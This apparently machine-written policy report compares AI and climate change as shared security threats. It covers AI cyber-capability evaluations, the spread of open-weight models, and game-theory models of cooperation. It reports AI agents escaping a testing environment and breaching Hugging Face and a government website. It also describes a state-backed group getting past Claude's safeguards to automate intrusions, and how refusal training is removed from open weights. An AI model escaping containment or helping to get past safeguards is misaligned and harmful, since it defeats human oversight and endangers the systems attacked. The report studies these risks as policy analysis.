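# AI as a National Security Threat and the Climate Change Analogy for Global Cooperation

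## The argument for treating AI like climate change

Since at least 2023, scientists, company heads and diplomats have compared the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) with climate change to argue for international cooperation on AI. They say that advanced AI threatens every country's security, that no government can remove the threat alone, and that governments should therefore act together, as they do on global warming. The comparison combines two ways of thinking about public dangers. The national security framing presents a problem as a threat to the state so that it gets the urgency, money and powers that governments give to defence, while climate diplomacy starts from a problem that all countries share.

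The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made the core of the argument on 23 September 2026, when he told the fifteen members of the UN Security Council that they faced a threat that "none can contain alone, and that does not respect the borders we defend" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, 2026). He named catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), concentration of power, and loss of control of AI as three global dangers. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said at the same meeting that no leader, company or nation could manage the technology alone (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

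Bengio's models for regulation, though, were medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and he did not mention climate change. That comparison comes from others, including Tamminen and Thomas Greminger, the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Tamminen's *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI* (2026) starts from the lessons of climate change. Greminger's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) lists climate change, the thinning ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation as threats on which states with opposed world views have worked together.

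This section uses four terms that need defining. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes such systems, as of May 2026, as able to write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help users plan multi-step operations, with uneven results. Developers usually keep their frontier models on servers they control, where they can refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. Non-state actors are people or groups outside any government; in this debate the term mostly means terrorists, criminals and hackers. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators'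 intentions and nobody can reliably stop them.

### The argument step by step

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI can cause grave harm.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to non-state actors.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. No state can protect itself alone.
5. Climate change has the same structure, and states cooperate on it.
6. So states should cooperate on AI, and they can.

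How far people accept the claim about grave harm depends on what they think AI is. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three views. People who hold the "mirage" view think AI is overhyped and worry about fraud, premature deployment and misallocated capital. On the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but manageable, and much of the risk comes from brittle deployment and from more people gaining access to its capabilities. People who see AI as an "autonomous power" expect systems that may escape human control altogether. Only the mirage view gives a reason to reject the argument at its first premise.

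Events in 2026 have given that premise some support. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told the Security Council that OpenAI agents had escaped their testing environment and breached his company's infrastructure. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the same day that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website in June, according to The Indian Express. These intrusions were real, but they were far from causing mass casualties, and escalation to that level is still a forecast.

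Some sceptics accept a narrower form of the premise. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims in the environmental movement, doubts that AI systems act on motives of their own. It nonetheless describes AI as a powerful tool that governments, non-state actors and criminals can put to terrible use, and points out that software can do damage without being autonomous.

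AI capabilities are spreading. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Kyle Chan observes that several hundred dollars now buys access to models that perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Chan is concerned about uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with other available tools. A small group might run hundreds or thousands of agents in parallel to find weaknesses in a bank or a utility. Non-experts might get step-by-step help with making a pathogen and with dispersing it, which has been a bottleneck for would-be attackers.

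The price Chan cites shows only that capable models are cheap to use. Dangerous capabilities may not be as cheap to obtain, since developers try to block dangerous uses. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, adds that AI-assisted biological design becomes most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders and practical know-how circulates online. If Qi is right, the risk depends on institutions as much as on models, and governments can still act to reduce it after a capability has spread.

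The argument about loss of control does not depend on the premise that capable AI spreads. The agents that Bengio described to the council belonged to leading companies. Misuse by outsiders and accidents at the frontier are therefore separate arguments for cooperation. An agreement on misuse has to cover everyone who publishes or hosts a sufficiently capable model, whereas an agreement on frontier accidents has to bind the few organisations able to build the most advanced systems.

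AI, like climate change, could cause harm across borders. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in a television interview that AI's effects will reach everybody because it is digital, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* applies the point to terrorism, arguing that as AI capabilities spread, terrorist organisations could threaten the United States, China and the rest of the world.

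Chan describes a more exact mechanism, "safety arbitrage". If American developers block requests for help with a cyberattack and Chinese developers do not, or the reverse, an attacker uses the less restrictive system. Another contributor, Zheng Lefeng, adds that if the two countries reached an agreement, attackers could still look for a third. Open-weight models make the problem harder. The Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers do not apply to them.

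The same availability can help defenders. Delangue told the council that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted.

National measures can reduce the risk from AI, even if no state can protect itself alone. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula from security planning, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat covers the actors and their capabilities, vulnerability the weaknesses they can exploit, and consequence the damage that follows. A government can lower its vulnerability by repairing software and testing the systems its agencies use, and it can limit the consequences through public health plans and emergency communications. It cannot control the threat through domestic measures alone, because the threat depends partly on the safeguards that developers and governments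 elsewhere adopt. The claim that no state can protect itself alone is therefore defensible if it means that national defence leaves some risk that only other states' conduct can reduce. The larger that remaining risk, the stronger the case for cooperation, but nobody has established its size.

### What the climate precedent adds

Governments built the climate regime over several decades. In 1988 two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In 1992 states adopted the UN climate convention. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets goals and procedures and leaves binding duties to later protocols. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrialised countries, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own. E-International Relations' *From Rio to Paris* describes how hard it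 is, in all of these treaties, to get countries to consent to measures strong enough to limit warming.

Supporters of cooperation on AI read this history in opposite ways. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is hopeful, noting that after 27 annual UN climate conferences, solar power was cheaper than coal and carmakers had announced the end of the combustion engine. Hassabis saw a warning in the same record, telling The Guardian in October 2023 that the international community had taken too long over climate change and that the world "can't afford the same delay with AI".

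The climate precedent bears on whether states can cooperate on AI. The case that they should cooperate rests on the danger and the limits of national defence, and would hold even if nobody had ever signed a climate treaty. The climate record is evidence that rivals will negotiate for decades over a shared danger and reach agreements. It is weaker evidence that they will act in time, which those who expect AI to advance quickly need to show.

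Weak international institutions are another reason to doubt that cooperation is feasible. Chatham House, a London research institute, finds that most international bodies cannot constrain powerful states and companies, and that the UN's consensus procedures could reduce an AI agreement to the weakest terms every member would accept. Michael O'Hanlon, responding to Chan, argues that computers and biological laboratories are also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because they lack a large, distinctive physical footprint, but he still thinks cooperation is worth attempting.

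### Three uses of the analogy

People who say AI is "like climate change" may be making a claim about its urgency, the structure of the problem, or which institutions to copy. Much of the disagreement about the analogy comes from confusing these claims.

When the comparison is about urgency, it means that AI deserves attention on the same scale as climate change. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, compares the two as risks to civilisation. For climate change, it lists the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, binding disclosure rules for listed companies and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. For loss of control over AI, it finds little beyond a handful of underfunded national safety institutes. This argument depends only on the two dangers being comparable in size, not on their having similar causes or cures.

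Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said in May 2023 that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change (Fortune, 2023). But he thought the cure for climate change was obvious (stop burning carbon), while for AI it was "not at all clear what you should do". There is also a practical objection to relying on alarm. *Notes from the other existential risk*, published in the newsletter climatexai, describes how climate advocates spent years improving their graphs and rebutting denial in the hope that people would act once they had the facts.

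The more demanding structural claim is that AI resembles climate change in how one country's conduct affects another's safety, so each government is tempted to leave the burden of restraint to others. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* disputes this resemblance because climate change has measurable indicators and an increasingly solid scientific consensus, whereas states now compete over how to define the risks of AI. That disagreement makes it hard for governments to divide the work of reducing those risks.

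AI computing capacity is also concentrated in fewer countries than greenhouse gas emissions are. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover about nine-tenths of it, while no two countries account for a comparable share of emissions. This may make an agreement on frontier development easier to negotiate than a climate treaty, though either government could also block one.

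Institutional borrowing is the most modest of the three. In the 2023 interview with The Guardian, Hassabis proposed starting with something like the IPCC, then building a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and perhaps one day an auditing body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He also said that none of the analogies was "directly applicable". This is consistent with his proposal, because a scientific panel is useful wherever governments dispute the facts, whatever kind of problem they face.

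Scholars also borrow piecemeal from existing institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds proposals that combine functions of the IPCC, CERN, the IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency. The Indian opinion writer quoted above wants an IPCC-style body to establish shared facts but rejects a single treaty, arguing that a process that takes a decade to reach consensus cannot keep up with AI. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, which prefers aviation as a model, records that Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI and Türkiye proposed a UN convention at the UN General Assembly in September 2026.

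The structural similarity between AI and climate change can also be a reason for pessimism, as it was for Hassabis by February 2025. Just after the United States and Britain had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, he said, "Just look at climate. There seems to be less cooperation" (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025).

### Where the security framing and the analogy pull apart

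The argument depends on the security framing to be persuasive and on the climate analogy for its remedy, global cooperation, but the two are hard to reconcile. A government that treats AI as a matter of national security tries to protect its own population and territory, often against other governments, and may conclude that it is safest when it leads in AI. Climate negotiators, by contrast, assume that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so no country becomes safer by emitting more than its rivals.

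The day before Bengio's speech, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI and promised to keep the American lead over China, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. A government can take this position without doubting the danger. Kluth argues in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that both powers would be safer if they slowed down together, but each must assume that the other could cheat, so each may find it safer to keep racing. Stronger warnings can then add to the case for speed if a government fears a rival's AI more than its own.

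Security institutions also consider a narrower range of harms. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticises the September meeting because the Security Council's mandate for peace and security left out unemployment, discrimination and unequal access to technology. These may be more immediate concerns for many poorer countries, which a cooperative regime would need as members.

The two ways of thinking are closest when the threat comes from a third party. Zheng, writing in the same collection as Chan, argues that China and the United States can keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals without restraining each other's AI development. But Chan's proposals would require the two governments to exchange details of attempted misuse, including example prompts and outputs, and a rival could also use these to learn where a model's safeguards fail. O'Hanlon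 doubted that such measures would work unless the major powers acted with shared purpose, and ended his reply by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence.

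## Claude Mythos Preview and the spread of dangerous capabilities to non-state actors

When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned that hacking skills like the model's would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes this warning and reviews what has happened since. Mythos also helped prompt a protocol between the United States and China. It is a good case for testing the premise that dangerous capabilities reach non-state actors, because Anthropic kept the model closed, the British government measured what it could do, and Chinese developers have since published the weights of models that approach it.

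### What the British tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to go from a first foothold to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) per attempt.

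According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos was the first model to finish the simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos, which finished in six of ten attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in three. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

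Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. For three completions in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent. The results do show that a model can complete a long attack without human help, which is what a small group short of skilled people would want.

The simulation is easier than a real attack in several ways. The model starts inside the network, and AISI has made sure that the attack can be completed. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would alert a real security team. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The demonstrated skill may still be enough for criminals who choose weak targets.

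Hacking ability also seems hard to keep out of capable models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees it as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer that only wants to build a better programming assistant may therefore also make it better at hacking, and more developers could do this as the methods for building such assistants spread.

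### Two routes to non-state actors

An outsider can get hold of such a capability by reaching a closed model or by waiting for an open-weight model to catch up.

Malicious users can gain access to a closed model by opening an account under false pretences and hiding the purpose of their work from the model. Stealing the weights would be more serious, because the thief could run the model on private machines, where the developer could not monitor its use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic try to limit access through fraudulent accounts by requiring organisations to register before they use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

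Government intervention went further in June 2026, suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. Nationality is a crude filter because it shuts out foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers and does not stop criminals at home. The suspension also does nothing about open-weight models. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time.

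A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer use many safeguards, such as monitoring users. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when a model released this way has dangerous capabilities. The safeguards on the Chinese models that AISI tested barely hindered its work.

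Cost is not a major obstacle either. AISI calculated that a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro was also the weakest of the three.

The two routes may be connected. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 by distillation, training it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports the allegation and notes that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the allegation is true, access to a closed model also shortens the wait for an open one, and stricter control of accounts would slow both routes.

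### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches in tests and counting the months between their releases. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. Its earlier estimate was three months.

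In July, AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. The lower end comes from short, separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper end comes from the long simulations, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro fits this range less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks. AISI regards the simulations as the weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

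American government tests produced similar results for GLM-5.2 and less alarming ones for DeepSeek. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, but that its overall ability matched only that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier across several fields, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). By contrast, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. The lag thus depends on the task, and it tends to be longer when a model has to sustain a plan over many steps.

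The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent tool without safeguards.

### Did the capability arrive on schedule?

AISI first reported a completed run of The Last Ones in April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model should have matched that performance between August and November. This forecast was rough because AISI had measured the lag on models released before the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

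The first candidate came early, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It was still well short of the frontier, reaching step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5.

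| Model | Weights | Completed runs of The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | Closed | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The gap was larger on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. The best American models achieved the most severe kind of attack in the test for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never achieved it.

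The stronger candidate is Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model. In early October Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, judged that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold Mythos set in April. That would put the lag at a little under five months, inside the forecast range.

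Lambert says he is not a cybersecurity expert, and a result for GLM-5.3 on The Last Ones would be better evidence than his reading of the published scores. His view has some practical support, since Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser and build a working attack on it. An open-weight model has therefore probably matched the cyber capability of the April version of Mythos. Applying the same lag to the version that AISI reported on in May gives a window of September to December, and the evidence that any open-weight model has matched that version is weaker.

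### Biology

A model can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers. Making a biological weapon also takes manual work in a laboratory, so a novice may still be unable to make one even with help from a model that answers questions well.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of virology tasks in a laboratory, either with help from AI models or with only the internet. The primary measure was how many completed the whole workflow. In the AI group, 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference well within chance.

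These percentages represent four and five people, respectively. With so few completions, the trial could have detected only a very large benefit, so its null result does not rule out a moderate one. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered the novices, to 2.62. This analysis is weaker evidence than the planned test because the researchers chose it after seeing the results, though the AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks.

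The participants used models from mid-2025, roughly a year older than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its June 2026 system card for those two models (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

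That is a company's assessment of its own product, and it concerns different people from those in the trial. Well-resourced actors already have laboratories and trained staff, and many of them are states. Together, the two sources offer little evidence that AI has already made untrained individuals a biological threat, and somewhat more that it could help an organised group. Anthropic's assessment depends a good deal on safeguards, which users could strip from an open-weight model of the same ability. It is unclear how soon such a model will exist, since the lag AISI reported applies only to hacking.

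### Who has misused AI so far

The best-known case of AI-assisted hacking is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it tracks as GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The campaign shows that attackers can get past the safeguards of a closed model. It is weak evidence about what an amateur or a terrorist cell could do, though people often cite it as proof that AI puts advanced attacks within anyone's reach. A state-sponsored group has experienced operators who can choose targets, prepare the tools and correct the model's mistakes.

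Evidence about criminals is more recent. Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* cites a Reuters report of 19 October 2026 that a cybercriminal had used AI agents to hack into more than 100 companies. Two days later Microsoft announced that a hacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks aimed at hundreds of organisations. If these accounts are right, individuals outside government are already attacking on a scale that used to require a team. But without knowing whether the attackers used open or closed models, nobody can tell how they got the capability or whether tighter control of accounts would have stopped them.

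The most widespread danger that month came by a third route, a leak of security research. Researchers working with closed models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites. Sundararajan recounts in *Black October* that details leaked before a repair was ready. Attempted attacks then rose from thousands to millions, according to the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Keeping a model closed gives no protection once knowledge of a flaw gets out, because attackers can use what the model found without having a model like Mythos themselves.

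Lambert had argued shortly before this that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected existing trouble to accelerate, with more incidents, but he did not expect a sudden change in the level of risk. On 30 October, after a run of serious disclosures and hacks, he wrote that he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. He contrasted it with podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

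The record up to the end of October fits Lambert's expectation better. Google's researchers found that the number of flaws publicly disclosed each month had doubled during the year, and the people who respond to attacks were under strain, but essential services had not collapsed. However, GLM-5.3 had been publicly available for only two months, and attackers may need longer to organise. Governments that take the security framing seriously worry mainly about rare, very large attacks, and a few quiet months are little evidence that such attacks won't happen.

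### Open models in the hands of defenders

Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model during the July breach, as its chief executive Clément Delangue told the Security Council. This is a reason not to treat open models only as a danger. Defenders have to examine real attacks and flaws, and a closed model's safeguards may block that work because it looks like an attacker's.

Despite its warnings, AISI accepts that open models have practical benefits. An organisation can adapt an open model to its needs and run it on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer. The developer also cannot alter or withdraw the model later. After the June suspension, that last benefit matters most outside the United States. A hospital or electricity company that loses access to an American model during an attack cannot wait for the policy to change, but a model on its own servers would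 keep working.

Delangue's example does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers. His company hosts open models and has a commercial interest in keeping them unrestricted. It also has skilled engineers, which many potential victims lack. Much of the large-scale repair work in October relied on closed models. OpenAI led a team that developed fixes for PHP, and Anthropic's Claude apparently helped find many of the more than 1,400 flaws that Microsoft fixed in a single update.

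Repairs also take time to reach everyone. The first PHP fix did not cover older versions of the language, and volunteers did much of the work. An attacker needs only one site whose owner has not installed the update. Defenders with early access to a better model can prevent such attacks, but only if they find and repair the flaws and persuade users to update before open-weight models catch up.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the frontier. OpenAI sells closed models that compete with them, so he has an interest too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* similarly argues that open models are within a few months of the best closed ones in ability but remain far behind in safety.

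Z.ai tried to compromise by delaying the public release for two weeks so that selected security partners could evaluate the model first. That is a short head start compared with the months by which closed models have led. The delay was also voluntary, as no international agreement required it, even though the release affected the security of every country whose computers run vulnerable software.

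## How the cooperation problem differs between climate change and AI

A single company can raise the risk for every country by publishing a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Greenhouse gases also cross borders, but they come from millions of sources, few of which matter much alone. This difference affects how many governments must join an agreement and what each of them risks if another violates it.

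### Three types of global public good

A global public good is a benefit, such as a stable climate, that all countries enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes a group of scientists who met in Venice and concluded that governments need to recognise AI safety as a global public good too. Public goods encourage free riding, which means enjoying the benefit while others pay for it. A national government can deal with this by taxing its citizens, but there is no world government to tax states, so states keep an agreement only as long as it serves them better than leaving.

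In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) distinguishes three types of global public good by whose effort counts:

- Aggregate effort goods depend on the sum of what all countries do. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an example, because it does not matter where the cuts take place.
- Weakest link goods depend on the country that does least. The world cannot stop vaccinating against a disease while one country still has it.
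- Single best effort goods need only one capable supplier. Once American researchers had developed polio vaccines, every country could use them.

In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett also classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest link good, because a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others.

Keeping a dangerous AI model away from terrorists and criminals is close to this type, because attackers can turn to whichever developer is least careful. The fit is imperfect because most countries have no developer able to build such a model, so lax rules there make little difference yet. Open-weight models also soon catch up with closed ones, so careful developers working together can only delay attackers' access.

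Small countries can also matter more for AI risk than for climate change. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate. But a country of that size would matter a great deal if a company there published the weights of a dangerous model.

Building defences can be a single best effort. According to Barrett's task force chapter, a country is likely to pay for such a good alone when its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The United States met this condition with the polio vaccines. An OpenAI-led team supplied a similar good when it repaired PHP, because any website owner can install the repair.

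However, suppliers tend to meet their own needs first. The same chapter cites an estimate that in 2000 the diseases of the world's poorest people accounted for 90 percent of the disease burden but received 10 percent of research money. Software companies could likewise fix the programs their customers run and neglect the older versions that poorer hospitals and ministries still use. A defensive tool is also no longer a public good if its owner can withhold it, as happened in June when foreign users lost access to Anthropic's models.

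Anomaly accuses Barrett of stretching the concept of a global public good too far, for instance by applying it to bans on cloning. He thinks the concept works best for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Stopping terrorists from making a pathogen passes this test, but slowing AI development does not, because many governments want what faster development might bring. Calling all of AI safety a global public good therefore hides a disagreement about how much restraint is good for everyone.

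### Two examples in numbers

Suppose ten equal countries can each cut one unit of emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 10 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 2. The total benefits are 20, but the country that makes the cut has a net loss of 8.

If all ten countries make the cut, each is 10 better off (20 in benefits minus 10 in costs). If one stays out while the other nine cut, it gains 18. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each country is 8 better off staying out, whatever the others do. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a government certain that the others will cut still has no selfish reason to join them. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a trade penalty on countries that stay out.

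The real incentives can be worse than this. When some countries cut their pollution, their industries' costs rise, and production may move to countries that have made no cuts. Barrett's chapter calls this trade leakage.

In the weakest link example, by contrast, self-interest is enough to make a country cooperate if it is sure the others will. Suppose that safeguards against the release of a dangerous model cost each country 3 units, and save it 20 only if every country's safeguards hold. If the others' safeguards hold, a country gains a net 17 units by maintaining its own.

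Now suppose that each of the other countries fails with a probability of 5 percent. With ten countries, the chance that none of the other nine fails is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. The expected gain from a country's own safeguards is then about 12.6, well above the 3 it gives up to maintain them. With fifty countries, the chance that none of the other forty-nine fails is 0.95⁴⁹, or about 0.08, and the expected gain falls to about 1.6. This is less than 3, so a government may drop its safeguards even though it wants the same outcome as everyone else. At this failure rate, the expected gain falls below 3 once there are thirty-eight countries.

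Adding countries to the climate example would not have this effect. Each cut would benefit more people, and the country making it would still lose 8.

The remedies differ too. In the weakest link example with fifty countries, reducing each country's chance of failure from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the expected gain to about 12.2. Rich countries could therefore gain more by helping others secure their models than by further tightening their own safeguards. They did something similar with smallpox, contributing about $100 million to an eradication campaign that some poor countries could not have completed alone. According to Barrett's chapter, a treaty can help supply an aggregate effort good but may be the wrong instrument for a weakest link good, because every country must take part and states are free to stay out of treaties.

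The example exaggerates the problem in two ways. First, it assumes that failures are unrelated, but a new and cheap way of building a dangerous model might defeat several countries' safeguards at once. If failures tend to happen together, the chance that every country's safeguards work is higher than the example calculates. Second, it treats one failure as a total loss, although a country can still limit the damage. Barrett expected governments to rely on limiting the damage from bioterrorism, because each country gets only a fraction of the global benefit of its own prevention and cannot count on others to stop an attack. Each is therefore likely to spend less on prevention and more on measures such as stockpiling vaccines.

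### Known and unknown danger points

Climate change may involve thresholds beyond which the damage becomes catastrophic. A threshold can make cooperation easier, because a country's own emissions cuts may be needed to prevent the catastrophe. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of large emitters such as China and the United States. If one of them is confident that enough others will cut emissions, it gains by cutting its own, since this prevents the catastrophe. The prisoners' dilemma then becomes a coordination game, in which each country is better off cooperating as long as enough others do.

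Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They found that players almost always cooperated when they knew where the threshold was, even if they did not know how large the loss would be, but that cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty it takes. At the University of Magdeburg in Germany, 500 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five versions of the game. Each player had €11 to spend on chips that stood for emission cuts. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and another ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought earned every group member €0.05, but if the group fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15. Players also held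 €20 they could not spend, so that nobody would end up owing money.

When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, each member of a group that shared the purchases equally ended up with €32.50. If nobody bought anything, each ended up with €16. Before buying, the players told each other how much they planned to contribute, but these pledges were not binding.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
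|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The payoffs explain the sudden drop. A player who buys another expensive chip pays €1 and gets €0.05 back, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of 10 chips, that purchase reduces the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. Within a range of 20 chips, it is worth only €0.75, less than the net cost. The purchase stops being worthwhile when the range exceeds about 15.8 chips.

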